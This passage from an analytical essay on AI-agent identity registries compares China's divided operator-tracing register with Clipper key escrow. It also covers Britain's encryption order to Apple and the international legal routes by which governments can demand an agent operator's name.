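4. She installs a connector, a program supplied by SIC, on the computer where her agent runs. The agent has its own pair of keys. SIC records the public key under P-52, and the private key stays with the agent.
5. SIC issues a credential that ties the agent's key to P-52, and CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

She completes the first three steps only once and repeats the last two for each additional agent. A company follows a similar process, except that SIC checks it against the national business register.

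The division works only if SIC cannot work backwards from 7731 to a name, which the builders list among their assumptions. They do not publish the formula for the pseudonym, but a plain hash of the person's identity number would be easy to reverse. A Chinese identity number has 18 digits, made up of an area code, a date of birth, a three-digit serial number and a check digit. With about 3,000 areas, a century of birth dates and 1,000 serial numbers, there are roughly 110 billion possibilities, which a computer testing a billion a second could try in two minutes. Adding a secret to the hash that only the identity service knows would prevent this.

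Registration is voluntary under present law. The builders expect pressure to come from services that refuse agents without a credential.

### From an order to a name

When heron-41 buys headphones from a shop in Hangzhou, its connector uses the credential to produce a fresh proof that a verified person is responsible for the agent. The proof contains neither her name nor 7731 nor P-52. The shop checks the proof and keeps it, and heron-41 can also sign the order itself. If the agent then sends in sixty false photographs, a trace works like this:

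1. The shop takes its records to a court or the police.
2. That authority orders SIC to produce the pseudonym behind heron-41, and SIC answers 7731.
3. The authority separately orders the identity service to say who 7731 is, and the service names the consultant.

SIC never learns the operator's name, and the identity service never learns which agent caused the request. Only the authority receives both answers. The shop cannot start a trace itself, so it gets nothing if the police are not interested in its loss and no court takes the case. The builders argue that a private route to the name would also serve the businesses that the system is meant to protect operators from.

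| | Holds | Can work out alone |
|---|---|---|
| One shop | Heron-41's address, proofs and orders | What heron-41 did there |
| Several shops together | The same address in each shop's records | What heron-41 did at all of them |
| CNNIC | Heron-41's address, public key and network location | Where to reach the agent |
| SIC | 7731, P-52, and the keys and addresses of all the consultant's agents | Which agents have the same operator |
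| Identity service | 7731 and the consultant's name | That she signed up with SIC, but not for which agents |
| An authority that can order both agencies | Whatever it demands from each | Her name, and all her agents if it asks for them |

The second row shows a weakness that the Dublin registry did not have. In Dublin, heron-41 had a different name at every shop. Here it has the same address everywhere, and the only pairwise pseudonym is 7731, which no shop ever sees. Shops that share their records can therefore assemble the agent's whole history. If an agent books one family's medical appointments, its activity may reveal its operator, whatever the register hides. The shops would still not learn which other agents she runs, because the proofs leave out P-52.

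Attribution also has a gap when heron-41 starts helpers that use the same connector, because they share its key and nobody can tell from a signature which agent acted.

### Beside Clipper

| | Clipper, 1994 | China's register, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in escrow | The permanent key of each chip, which opens its calls | The link between an agent and its operator's legal name |
| Who holds the halves | NIST and a Treasury office | SIC and the police ministry's identity service |
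| Who can order both | An agency that certifies its authority for a wiretap | A court or law-enforcement body with a valid legal order |
| What a thief of one half gets | A random number that reveals nothing about the key | From SIC, a list of each unnamed person's agents; from the identity service, the names of people who registered |

Each half of a Clipper key was useless without the other, but each half of the Chinese register is a readable list. SIC's list alone would be useful to a thief who could guess some of the operators' names from their agents' behaviour, and the identity service's list shows who has registered to run agents.

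Both systems place the two halves under one national government. China's arrangement has a further problem, because the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. When the police want to unmask an operator, one of the two orders goes to a service of their own ministry, and only the order to SIC goes to an outside agency. In 1994, by contrast, the FBI ran neither of the two escrow offices.

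The division also depends on a setting. The identity service can send plain names to government agencies that are specifically authorised by law to receive them, but SIC chose the mode that returns only a pseudonym. The builders present the split as a privacy rule inherited from the national service. That is true for ordinary websites, but for a state body like SIC, a new legal authorisation could merge the two lists for everyone who registered afterwards.

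### Three old objections

The builders cite the 1997 and 2015 reports in which Abelson and colleagues argued against exceptional access, and they answer three of the arguments.

**A single target.** Abelson and colleagues warned that whoever kept the keys would attract thieves. The builders consider this answered because no single database or key can unmask anybody. This does protect against a burglar, a bribed clerk or an improper demand that reaches only one agency. But the protection weakens over the years because the pseudonyms never change. A thief who copied SIC's list in 2027 could match it with the identity service's list in 2035. If each agency independently had a 5% chance of a leak every year, there would be a 16% chance that both had leaked within ten years. If the agencies replaced all the pseudonyms every year and deleted the old ones, a thief would need both lists from the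 same year, and the risk would fall to about 2.5%.

The second warning was that access systems add complexity, which brings flaws. The builders say they partly addressed this by separating two institutions instead of inventing a new cryptographic protocol. That answer doesn't cover the connector, a program every registered agent has to use to prove that it has an operator. The connector's key can both sign the agent's actions and decrypt messages sent to the agent. The builders state that the private key never leaves the agent, but operators have to take their word for it, much as Clipper's users had to take the NSA's word for Skipjack. If the connector secretly copied keys, the system would give access to agents' messages as well as their operators' names.

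**Precedent.** Building lawful access in one place makes it normal, and other governments may then demand it too. The builders acknowledge that nothing in their design answers this. (They do predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them.)

### What the rules have to prevent

The builders say their split is institutional, not cryptographic. To run a trace, two offices each look something up in a table. The builders concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, but say they did not use one because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which they had no power to do, and because the state would have appointed the openers anyway.

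Each agency may answer only a valid legal order, but no technical check stops it from answering an improper one. The protection depends on the staff who read the order and the law that binds them, as it did with Clipper's escrow holders.

Each agency can log its own step. SIC's log would show which agent's pseudonym it disclosed, when, and on what authority, and the identity service's log would show which pseudonym it resolved and when. The builders warn that joining the logs into a full record of a trace requires holding both halves, which the division is supposed to prevent. They suggest an oversight body with the power to demand both logs, a reform they say is still needed.

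An auditor could catch some abuses without the pseudonyms, however. If both agencies recorded the case number of every order, any lookup at the identity service with no matching request at SIC would need an explanation.

No one tells the operator about a trace. The builders write that only the authority that ordered it could give notice, since neither agency knows that anyone has identified a person. But the identity service has looked up the consultant's name and has an app on her phone. It could tell her that an authority had asked who was behind her SIC pseudonym, without knowing which agent was involved. SIC could also warn P-52 through its own app without knowing her name. The lack of notice is therefore a policy choice, and South Korea made the opposite one in 2024.

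The builders also claim that nobody can frame an innocent person. This seems right for outsiders, who would have to pass the police ministry's identity check, but it is less clear for a corrupt SIC employee. Linking a second agent to P-52 does not involve the ministry, so an employee might add a key to the consultant's record and sign orders with it. The consultant could defend herself if the register had to keep her signature on every link and a court asked to see it.

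### Straw operators

A trace can work correctly at every step and still lead to the wrong person. A fraudster might pay a student to register an agent, threaten a relative into doing it, or use a stolen identity to get someone through the identity check. The face scan makes a stolen identity harder to use than it would be with a photograph of a passport, but it doesn't stop the student, who is using his own identity. The builders expect a black market in verified people, as other real-name systems have had, and they concede that finding the real operator may take an ordinary investigation after the trace.

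A straw operator is especially good value in this system because he shows his face once and can then link any number of agents. If each identity could have only one agent, a shop that limits each new agent to one £90 refund would make a £50 black-market identity barely worth buying. Under the Chinese system, a single student could link sixty agents, and each would claim one refund while appearing to the shop as a separate customer with its own address. The fraudster would again collect £5,400, and the identity would cost him less than £1 per agent.

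Repeating the face scan for every agent would make running sixty agents more work, because the student would have to appear sixty times. It would also burden honest operators, who may start agents every day. SIC could also limit the number of agents per person without knowing any names, since it records all sixty under the same pseudonym. Another option is for the register to give each shop a pairwise pseudonym for the operator, as anonymous credentials do, so that the Hangzhou shop could tell that the sixty agents belonged to one customer.

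A trace to a straw operator can still help investigators. The student may know who paid him, or may have a message or a bank transfer that leads to that person. He also has something to lose if he linked the agents knowingly, because he accepted responsibility for them by doing so. But he may be another victim, whose identity was used without his knowledge, and investigators cannot tell from the register which is the case.

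### One profile and one switch

Because SIC sees one pseudonym for all of the consultant's agents, it can build a profile of everything they are registered as. One order to the identity service would then attach her name to the whole profile. An investigator who needed to know only who ran heron-41 might also learn about the agent that manages her medical appointments, unless the order limited what SIC could disclose.

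SIC may learn more than its records contain if services have to ask it whether a credential is still valid. The builders make this criticism of the European Union's planned digital wallet, where an issuer could recognise its own signature if it saw a credential in use, perhaps during a check for cancelled ones. A service that sent heron-41's credential to SIC for such a check would tell SIC where the agent was shopping, but the service could avoid this by downloading a list of cancelled credentials instead.

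The builders considered using a new pseudonym for each agent. SIC could then no longer link the consultant's agents to one another, but it also could not cancel them all at once, and a limit on agents per person would be impossible to enforce. The builders describe this trade-off without resolving it.

Cancelling matters because shops can do almost nothing to exclude a person. If the Hangzhou shop blocks heron-41, its operator can link heron-42 the next day, and her bad reputation does not follow her. SIC can cut off all the agents under 7731, and services that check credentials will reject them from the next request. According to the builders, SIC may do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks, although it is technically able to act alone. The shop cannot request a cancellation. The builders have not settled which agencies may request one, whether it affects existing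 credentials or only new ones, how an operator can appeal, or whether anybody will publish statistics.

Clipper's escrow holders could help someone listen to a telephone but could not turn it off, whereas SIC can shut down an agent. A Chinese official who wanted to silence a critic's agents would need only SIC, so dividing the register between agencies would not prevent this. For an operator whose business depends on agents, a shutdown could be worse than being identified. The same power can also stop a runaway agent quickly.

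### The builders' own test

The builders propose three conditions for this kind of escrow. The agents' actions must have legal consequences, companies must threaten the operator more than the state does, and courts must credibly restrain whoever can order a trace. If the third condition fails, they advise against escrow. An operator who mainly fears the state should instead control her own disclosures, though she could then refuse to identify herself after causing harm.

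They do not say whether China passes. They state that its authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, and that the design changes how hard a trace is and what record it leaves, but not whether it is possible. They leave it to lawyers to say whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities, which is awkward because the whole justification depends on the answer and the register is meant for use in China. Their account gives some reasons for doubt, since they describe an independent oversight body, regular review of the tracing powers with an expiry date, and published totals of traces as things that ought to exist.

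The strongest point in the system's favour is that a shop that never receives a name cannot sell it, lose it to hackers or hand it over in answer to a subpoena. When DHS wanted the names of ICE's critics, it went to Meta, Google and Reddit. Under the Chinese arrangement, such companies would have had only the agents' addresses and records to hand over. But a government that could compel both agencies would not have needed to ask the companies, and no company could have objected on the user's behalf.

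### The planned launch

The builders scheduled the public launch of the divided register for the third quarter of 2026, after internal testing. By early December, no announcement of its opening and no figures for its use had appeared. Several other Chinese systems for identifying agents started or expanded in those months, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

In May the government set out a policy that includes a national platform to give agents digital IDs so that the authorities can trace them, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will have to file with the government. In June *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national standard for connecting agents. By late July the standard's backers had issued more than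 2,000 identity codes, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News. Those codes belong to the standard, so their number does not show how many people have used the divided register.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has its own agent identity network. *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a report in the local newspaper 厦门日报, describes a trial that began in Xiamen on 18 September, after one in Beijing. *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, in the financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that the institute has opened the network to the public.

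CNNIC, which issues addresses for the divided register, also launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that the platform identifies agents through domain names and certificates, and records registrations in a log that cannot be altered undetected. The article does not mention the police ministry or SIC. On 4 November, a platform for registering agents' identities opened at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), in China's main science newspaper, 科技日报, does not name the operator, so this platform could be the divided register, opening five weeks late, or a different system.

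The builders promised later versions of their paper with evidence from actual use, but no such version has surfaced, and neither has an independent study of the system. They listed what they hoped to report: the number of agents and operators, at least one failure, how often authorities traced somebody, and whether services use the proofs. Some numbers may appear only as ranges, and the government may withhold others. They also warned that a low number of traces might mean that the register deters misuse, that the system is new, or that hardly anyone has joined. Their list does not include how many orders the two agencies refused, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the legal check on tracing works.

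## Requests from foreign governments, 1996 to 2026

Only Chinese authorities can get names from China's divided register, but an agent registered there could cheat a shop in Spain, and the Spanish police would want to know who operates it. The US government faced the same problem with escrowed keys in the 1990s. American companies sold software worldwide, so police in Paris or Moscow would also want the keys held for the FBI, and the FBI would want keys held abroad.

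### The campaign for worldwide key recovery

In November 1996 the Clinton administration sent an envoy, David Aaron, to win over other governments. His instructions, in the US State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), were to promote "a global key recovery architecture" and seek agreement that governments should have timely access to keys or decrypted text across borders.

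That winter, American officials told the British that they wanted key recovery to dominate the commercial market, according to the US government's *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*. They admitted that they could not make it compulsory at home and had to rely on companies wanting spare copies of their keys. If another country had a lawful reason to read data whose key was held in the United States, the Americans expected to send the decrypted text rather than the key.

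In June 1996 the British government announced a similar plan to Parliament. It would license "trusted third parties", companies that would provide encryption services to the public (Hansard 1996). The government's *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997) gave the details. Using these companies would be voluntary, but any company that held its customers' keys would have to hand over those keys within about an hour of receiving a valid warrant.

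The British paper has an annex on foreign requests. It points out that criminals could register their keys abroad to escape the law at home, so each country would need the others' help. But the government did not want foreign police to go straight to British key holders. They might seek data that mattered to Britain's security, or investigate offences too minor to justify a wiretap in Britain. Every foreign request would therefore go to a British authority, which would issue its own warrant only if it was satisfied that:

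- a recognised authority had made the request
- that authority needed the key to deal with serious crime, or to protect its country's security or economy
- releasing the key would not harm Britain or a friendly state
- the other country would keep the key safe, use it only for the stated purpose and destroy it afterwards.

No international tribunal could review a refusal. The government also considered sending decrypted text, as the Americans had offered, but thought this would be too slow for live wiretaps. Agent registries, such as the one in Dublin, avoid that choice because they can send a foreign court one name and keep the means of looking up all the others.

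### Why no common system followed

In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines on cryptography, which it described as non-binding in its press release (OECD 1997). The OECD acknowledged a "diversity of views among Member countries" in its account of how experts drafted them. The guidelines allow governments to provide for lawful access to keys but take no position on whether they should. Their only provision on cross-border access is that countries may cooperate by agreement.

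The United States had wanted an endorsement of key escrow and did not get one, but any member could still adopt escrow. In *International Cryptography Policy*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, described this outcome as a rejection of key escrow, which goes too far.

Most countries had little to gain from a worldwide escrow system. According to the British paper, only the United States, France and Britain had policies on trusted third parties that involved key escrow. A country without escrow had no keys to exchange, and would have had to start collecting its own citizens' keys to join. Customers had even less reason to want such a system. Each additional country would have made it more useful to the police but less attractive to the people who had to buy it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether anyone would put trade secrets in a vault if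 foreign governments had access to the key.

Britain retreated first. A new government responded to criticism from business by making the licences voluntary in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Secure Electronic Commerce Statement* (1998). The statement instead proposed warrants that would compel anyone who had a key, including the user, to provide it. Parliament legislated on both in 2000, and that year's Electronic Communications Act states that its powers do not let ministers require anyone to deposit a key. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, had already found countries turning away from key escrow. The coalition opposed escrow, but the American retreat in 2000 supported its finding.

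### Britain's order to Apple

Britain later sought access to encrypted data without a network of key holders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The police still need a warrant for each person whose data they want.

Apple normally keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can decrypt them when it receives a warrant, so it is in effect the escrow holder for its own customers. With an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of the data exist only on the customer's devices. In January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the Home Office ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by this feature for users anywhere in the world, and to remove the encryption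 where "reasonably practicable".

Apple withdrew the feature from Britain instead, but still offers it elsewhere. New British customers cannot turn it on. Existing users there will have to turn it off, although as of November 2026 Apple had not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The dispute then went through several stages. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) summarise most of them in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases.

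| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The tribunal rejects the government's request to keep Apple's legal challenge secret. |
| August 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announces that Britain has agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. |
| September 2025 | The Home Office issues a new order, according to the Financial Times. |
| October 2025 | The tribunal dismisses Apple's challenge because circumstances have changed. |
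| July 2026 | Apple brings a second challenge. |
| November 2026 | The tribunal confirms that the government has given Apple a notice. |

The new order covers only British users (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). American pressure probably explains the change. Gabbard had expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and President Trump had compared the first order to what one hears about China. No court had ruled that Britain could not demand access to foreigners' data. People in Ireland or Kenya gained the same protection only because a powerful government had complained on Americans' behalf.

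The government told the tribunal that even confirming the notice existed would damage national security. The judges disagreed, partly because they inferred that officials had authorised briefings to the press. The government had also let Apple brief American officials. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, reports the tribunal's view that anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice. But the tribunal accepted that publishing the notice's content would cause damage, so the public still does not know exactly what Apple has to do. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

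The secrecy of the British order also limited what Apple could tell American legislators. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a government spokesperson's argument that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. The comparison is a good one for suspects in Britain, but it did not justify the first order, because a British search warrant does not cover a house in another country. The dispute over the narrower order is mainly about whether a company may sell British customers storage that it cannot open itself.

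A registry of agents could receive a similar order. If it had encrypted the names of the agents' operators so that its own staff could not read them, a government that wanted easier access could order it to keep a readable copy as well, and forbid it to tell anyone. It is unclear whether the British law would cover a registry, which does not carry or store messages for its customers.

### Four sets of rules for demanding a name

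Traditionally, police who need evidence from abroad ask their own government to send a request. An authority in the other country then obtains the evidence under its own law, much as Britain proposed for encryption keys in 1997. A panel appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Since then, several governments have agreed on faster ways to get evidence.

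| Rules | Where the demand goes | Must a judge in the receiving country approve a demand for a name? |
|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act, 2018 | Straight to the company | No |
| EU e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026 | Straight to the company's office or representative in another EU country | No |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention, 2022 | Straight to the company, unless the receiving country has opted out | No, but the receiving country can insist on seeing the demand and can stop it |
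| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | From one government to another | Only if the receiving country's own law requires it |

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can make a communications or cloud company under US jurisdiction produce data that it controls, wherever the data are stored. The act also lets the United States make agreements under which another country's authorities send orders straight to American companies. Agreements with Britain and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. Orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and a judge or another independent authority in the requesting country must be able to review them. The agreements matter mainly for messages, because American companies could already voluntarily give a customer's name to foreign police.

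Under the EU regulation, a judge or prosecutor in one member country can order a company in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A company that refuses can face a fine. An order for the content of messages must come from a judge, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities of the receiving country usually get a copy and a chance to object. For a customer's name, a prosecutor's approval is enough, the order can concern any crime, and nobody has to inform the receiving country. The authority that issued the order must tell the customer afterwards, though it may delay doing so.

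Like American law, the regulation treats the name as less private than the message. The eight-hour limit gives clerks little time to spot a forged emergency request, but the regulation provides for a secure system for sending orders, which should make forgery harder.

The second protocol to the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets an authority in one country send an order for a customer's name directly to a company in another. The requesting country cannot punish a company for refusing under this procedure, but after 30 days it can ask the receiving country to compel the company. A country can require that orders sent to its companies come from a prosecutor, a court or someone under independent supervision. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and Serbia and Japan provided the first two in 2023.

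The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Governments would help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime did not involve a computer. A country where insulting the president carries such a sentence could therefore ask for the name of an AI agent's operator if the agent had done so. The receiving country may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. But it does not have to, and two governments that jail critics could use the treaty to exchange names.

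### One agent, three countries

All four sets of rules are for criminal investigations, so none of them helps the shop in Leeds, which is bringing a civil claim to recover its £5,400. Its best route is to ask an Irish court to order the registry in Dublin to name heron-41's operator. In *Megaleasing v Barrett*, the Irish Supreme Court limited such orders to cases with very clear proof of wrongdoing. Sixty signed orders and sixty photographs of the same scratch would probably meet that standard.

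Other people might want the same name. Who has to approve depends on who is asking, and on where copies of the name are.

| Who wants the name | How they can get it | Does an Irish judge decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop in Leeds | An application to an Irish court | Yes |
| British police | A request from the British government to the Irish one | Yes |
| A French prosecutor, if heron-41 also cheated a shop in Lyon | An order straight to the registry under the EU regulation | No |
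| A US prosecutor, if an American cloud company stores the registry's file | An order to the cloud company | No |
| Canadian police | A request from the Canadian government to the Irish one | Yes |

The French route works only if the regulation covers agent registries. It covers domain-name registries, and an agent registry that issues addresses looks much like one, but a registry that only issues certificates may fall outside it. The American route would produce nothing useful if the registry encrypted its file before storing it and kept the key itself. Heron-41's provider may also have useful evidence. If it is an American company, the shop can ask a US federal court to order it to hand over account details for use in a foreign lawsuit, and those might identify the operator without any help from Dublin.

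The consultant lives in Toronto, so Canada has the most power over him. Its police can search his home, and its courts can order him to pay money. But until someone unmasks him, nobody knows that Canada is involved, so Canadian authorities have no reason to ask for his name and no chance to protect him from an improper request. A register could record each operator's country separately and notify that country's privacy regulator before releasing a name, but this would also narrow down who the operator was.

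### Shares in different countries

The registry could instead encrypt the names under a key split among holders in several countries. Suppose each foreign judge approves 90% of valid requests and 10% of improper ones, judges decide independently, and a government can always make a holder in its own country obey.

| Where the holders are | Valid request succeeds | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
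| One holder, in the requesting country | 100% | 100% |
| One holder, abroad | 90% | 10% |
| 2 of 3, with one in the requesting country | 99% | 19% |
| 2 of 3, all abroad | 97% | 3% |
| 3 of 3, with one in the requesting country | 81% | 1% |

If the three holders are in Ireland, Canada and England and any two shares are enough, a British government already controls one share and can ask both the Irish and the Canadian judge for the second. An improper request then succeeds about twice as often as it would against a single holder in Dublin. The split protects operators much better against governments that have no holder at home. Requiring all three shares stops a government from seeking out the more lenient judge, but it gives Canada a veto, and a country that refused every request would become a haven for fraudulent operators.

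The shortcuts for criminal investigations undo some of this protection. If the holders were in Ireland, France and Canada, and the EU regulation covered them, a French prosecutor could order both the French and the Irish holder to act. Those two shares would then be no better protected than if both were in France. The split is useful only if it crosses a border that direct orders do not, and a request across such a border may take months. The split also does not help if the registry keeps a readable copy of the passport it checked, because one government can order the registry to hand over the copy.

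### Will agent identity split along borders?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the builders of China's register, considers two countries that each have a register and whose agents do business with each other. Courts restrain the state in only one of them. The paper argues that this country must not answer the other's tracing requests unless they meet its own standard of due process. It predicts that the agent economy will therefore fragment at the boundary between the two.

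The first half of the argument matches what governments have done. Britain planned the same rule for keys in 1997. The CLOUD Act permits agreements only with countries that the US attorney general certifies as having robust protections for privacy and civil liberties. EU members allow direct orders among themselves, and every member has joined the same human rights convention. The UN convention is the main exception because it is open to every country, but it preserves each country's right to refuse requests.

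Trade will not necessarily split, because refusing to unmask an operator for a foreign government is different from refusing to deal with that country's agents. A shop that can afford a few frauds by unregistered agents can afford a few by foreign ones, and hiring lawyers in another country to recover £90 isn't worthwhile. Banks have more to lose, so if trade does split, it should happen in banking long before it happens in shops.

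Operators could also register in both countries. A consultant in Chengdu could give her agent a Chinese credential for Chinese customers and one from Dublin for European customers. She could keep selling to both, but her name would be in two escrows, and a government that could open either one could identify her. This would be worse for her privacy than fragmentation.

The Apple case suggests that the boundary may depend on what a government demands rather than on whether its courts are independent. Britain and the United States both have independent courts and share a data agreement, yet British customers lost a security feature that Americans kept. South Korea also had independent courts when its real-name rule led Google to turn off uploads on the local YouTube site. Both changes happened because a government demanded something that a company would not provide.

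The builders call their prediction falsifiable, but they give no date or measure and do not say which side of the boundary China falls on. A fair test would be whether European banks and shops accept Chinese agent credentials once enough agents carry them. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since trade disputes or worries about the software that SIC requires operators to install could also cause one.
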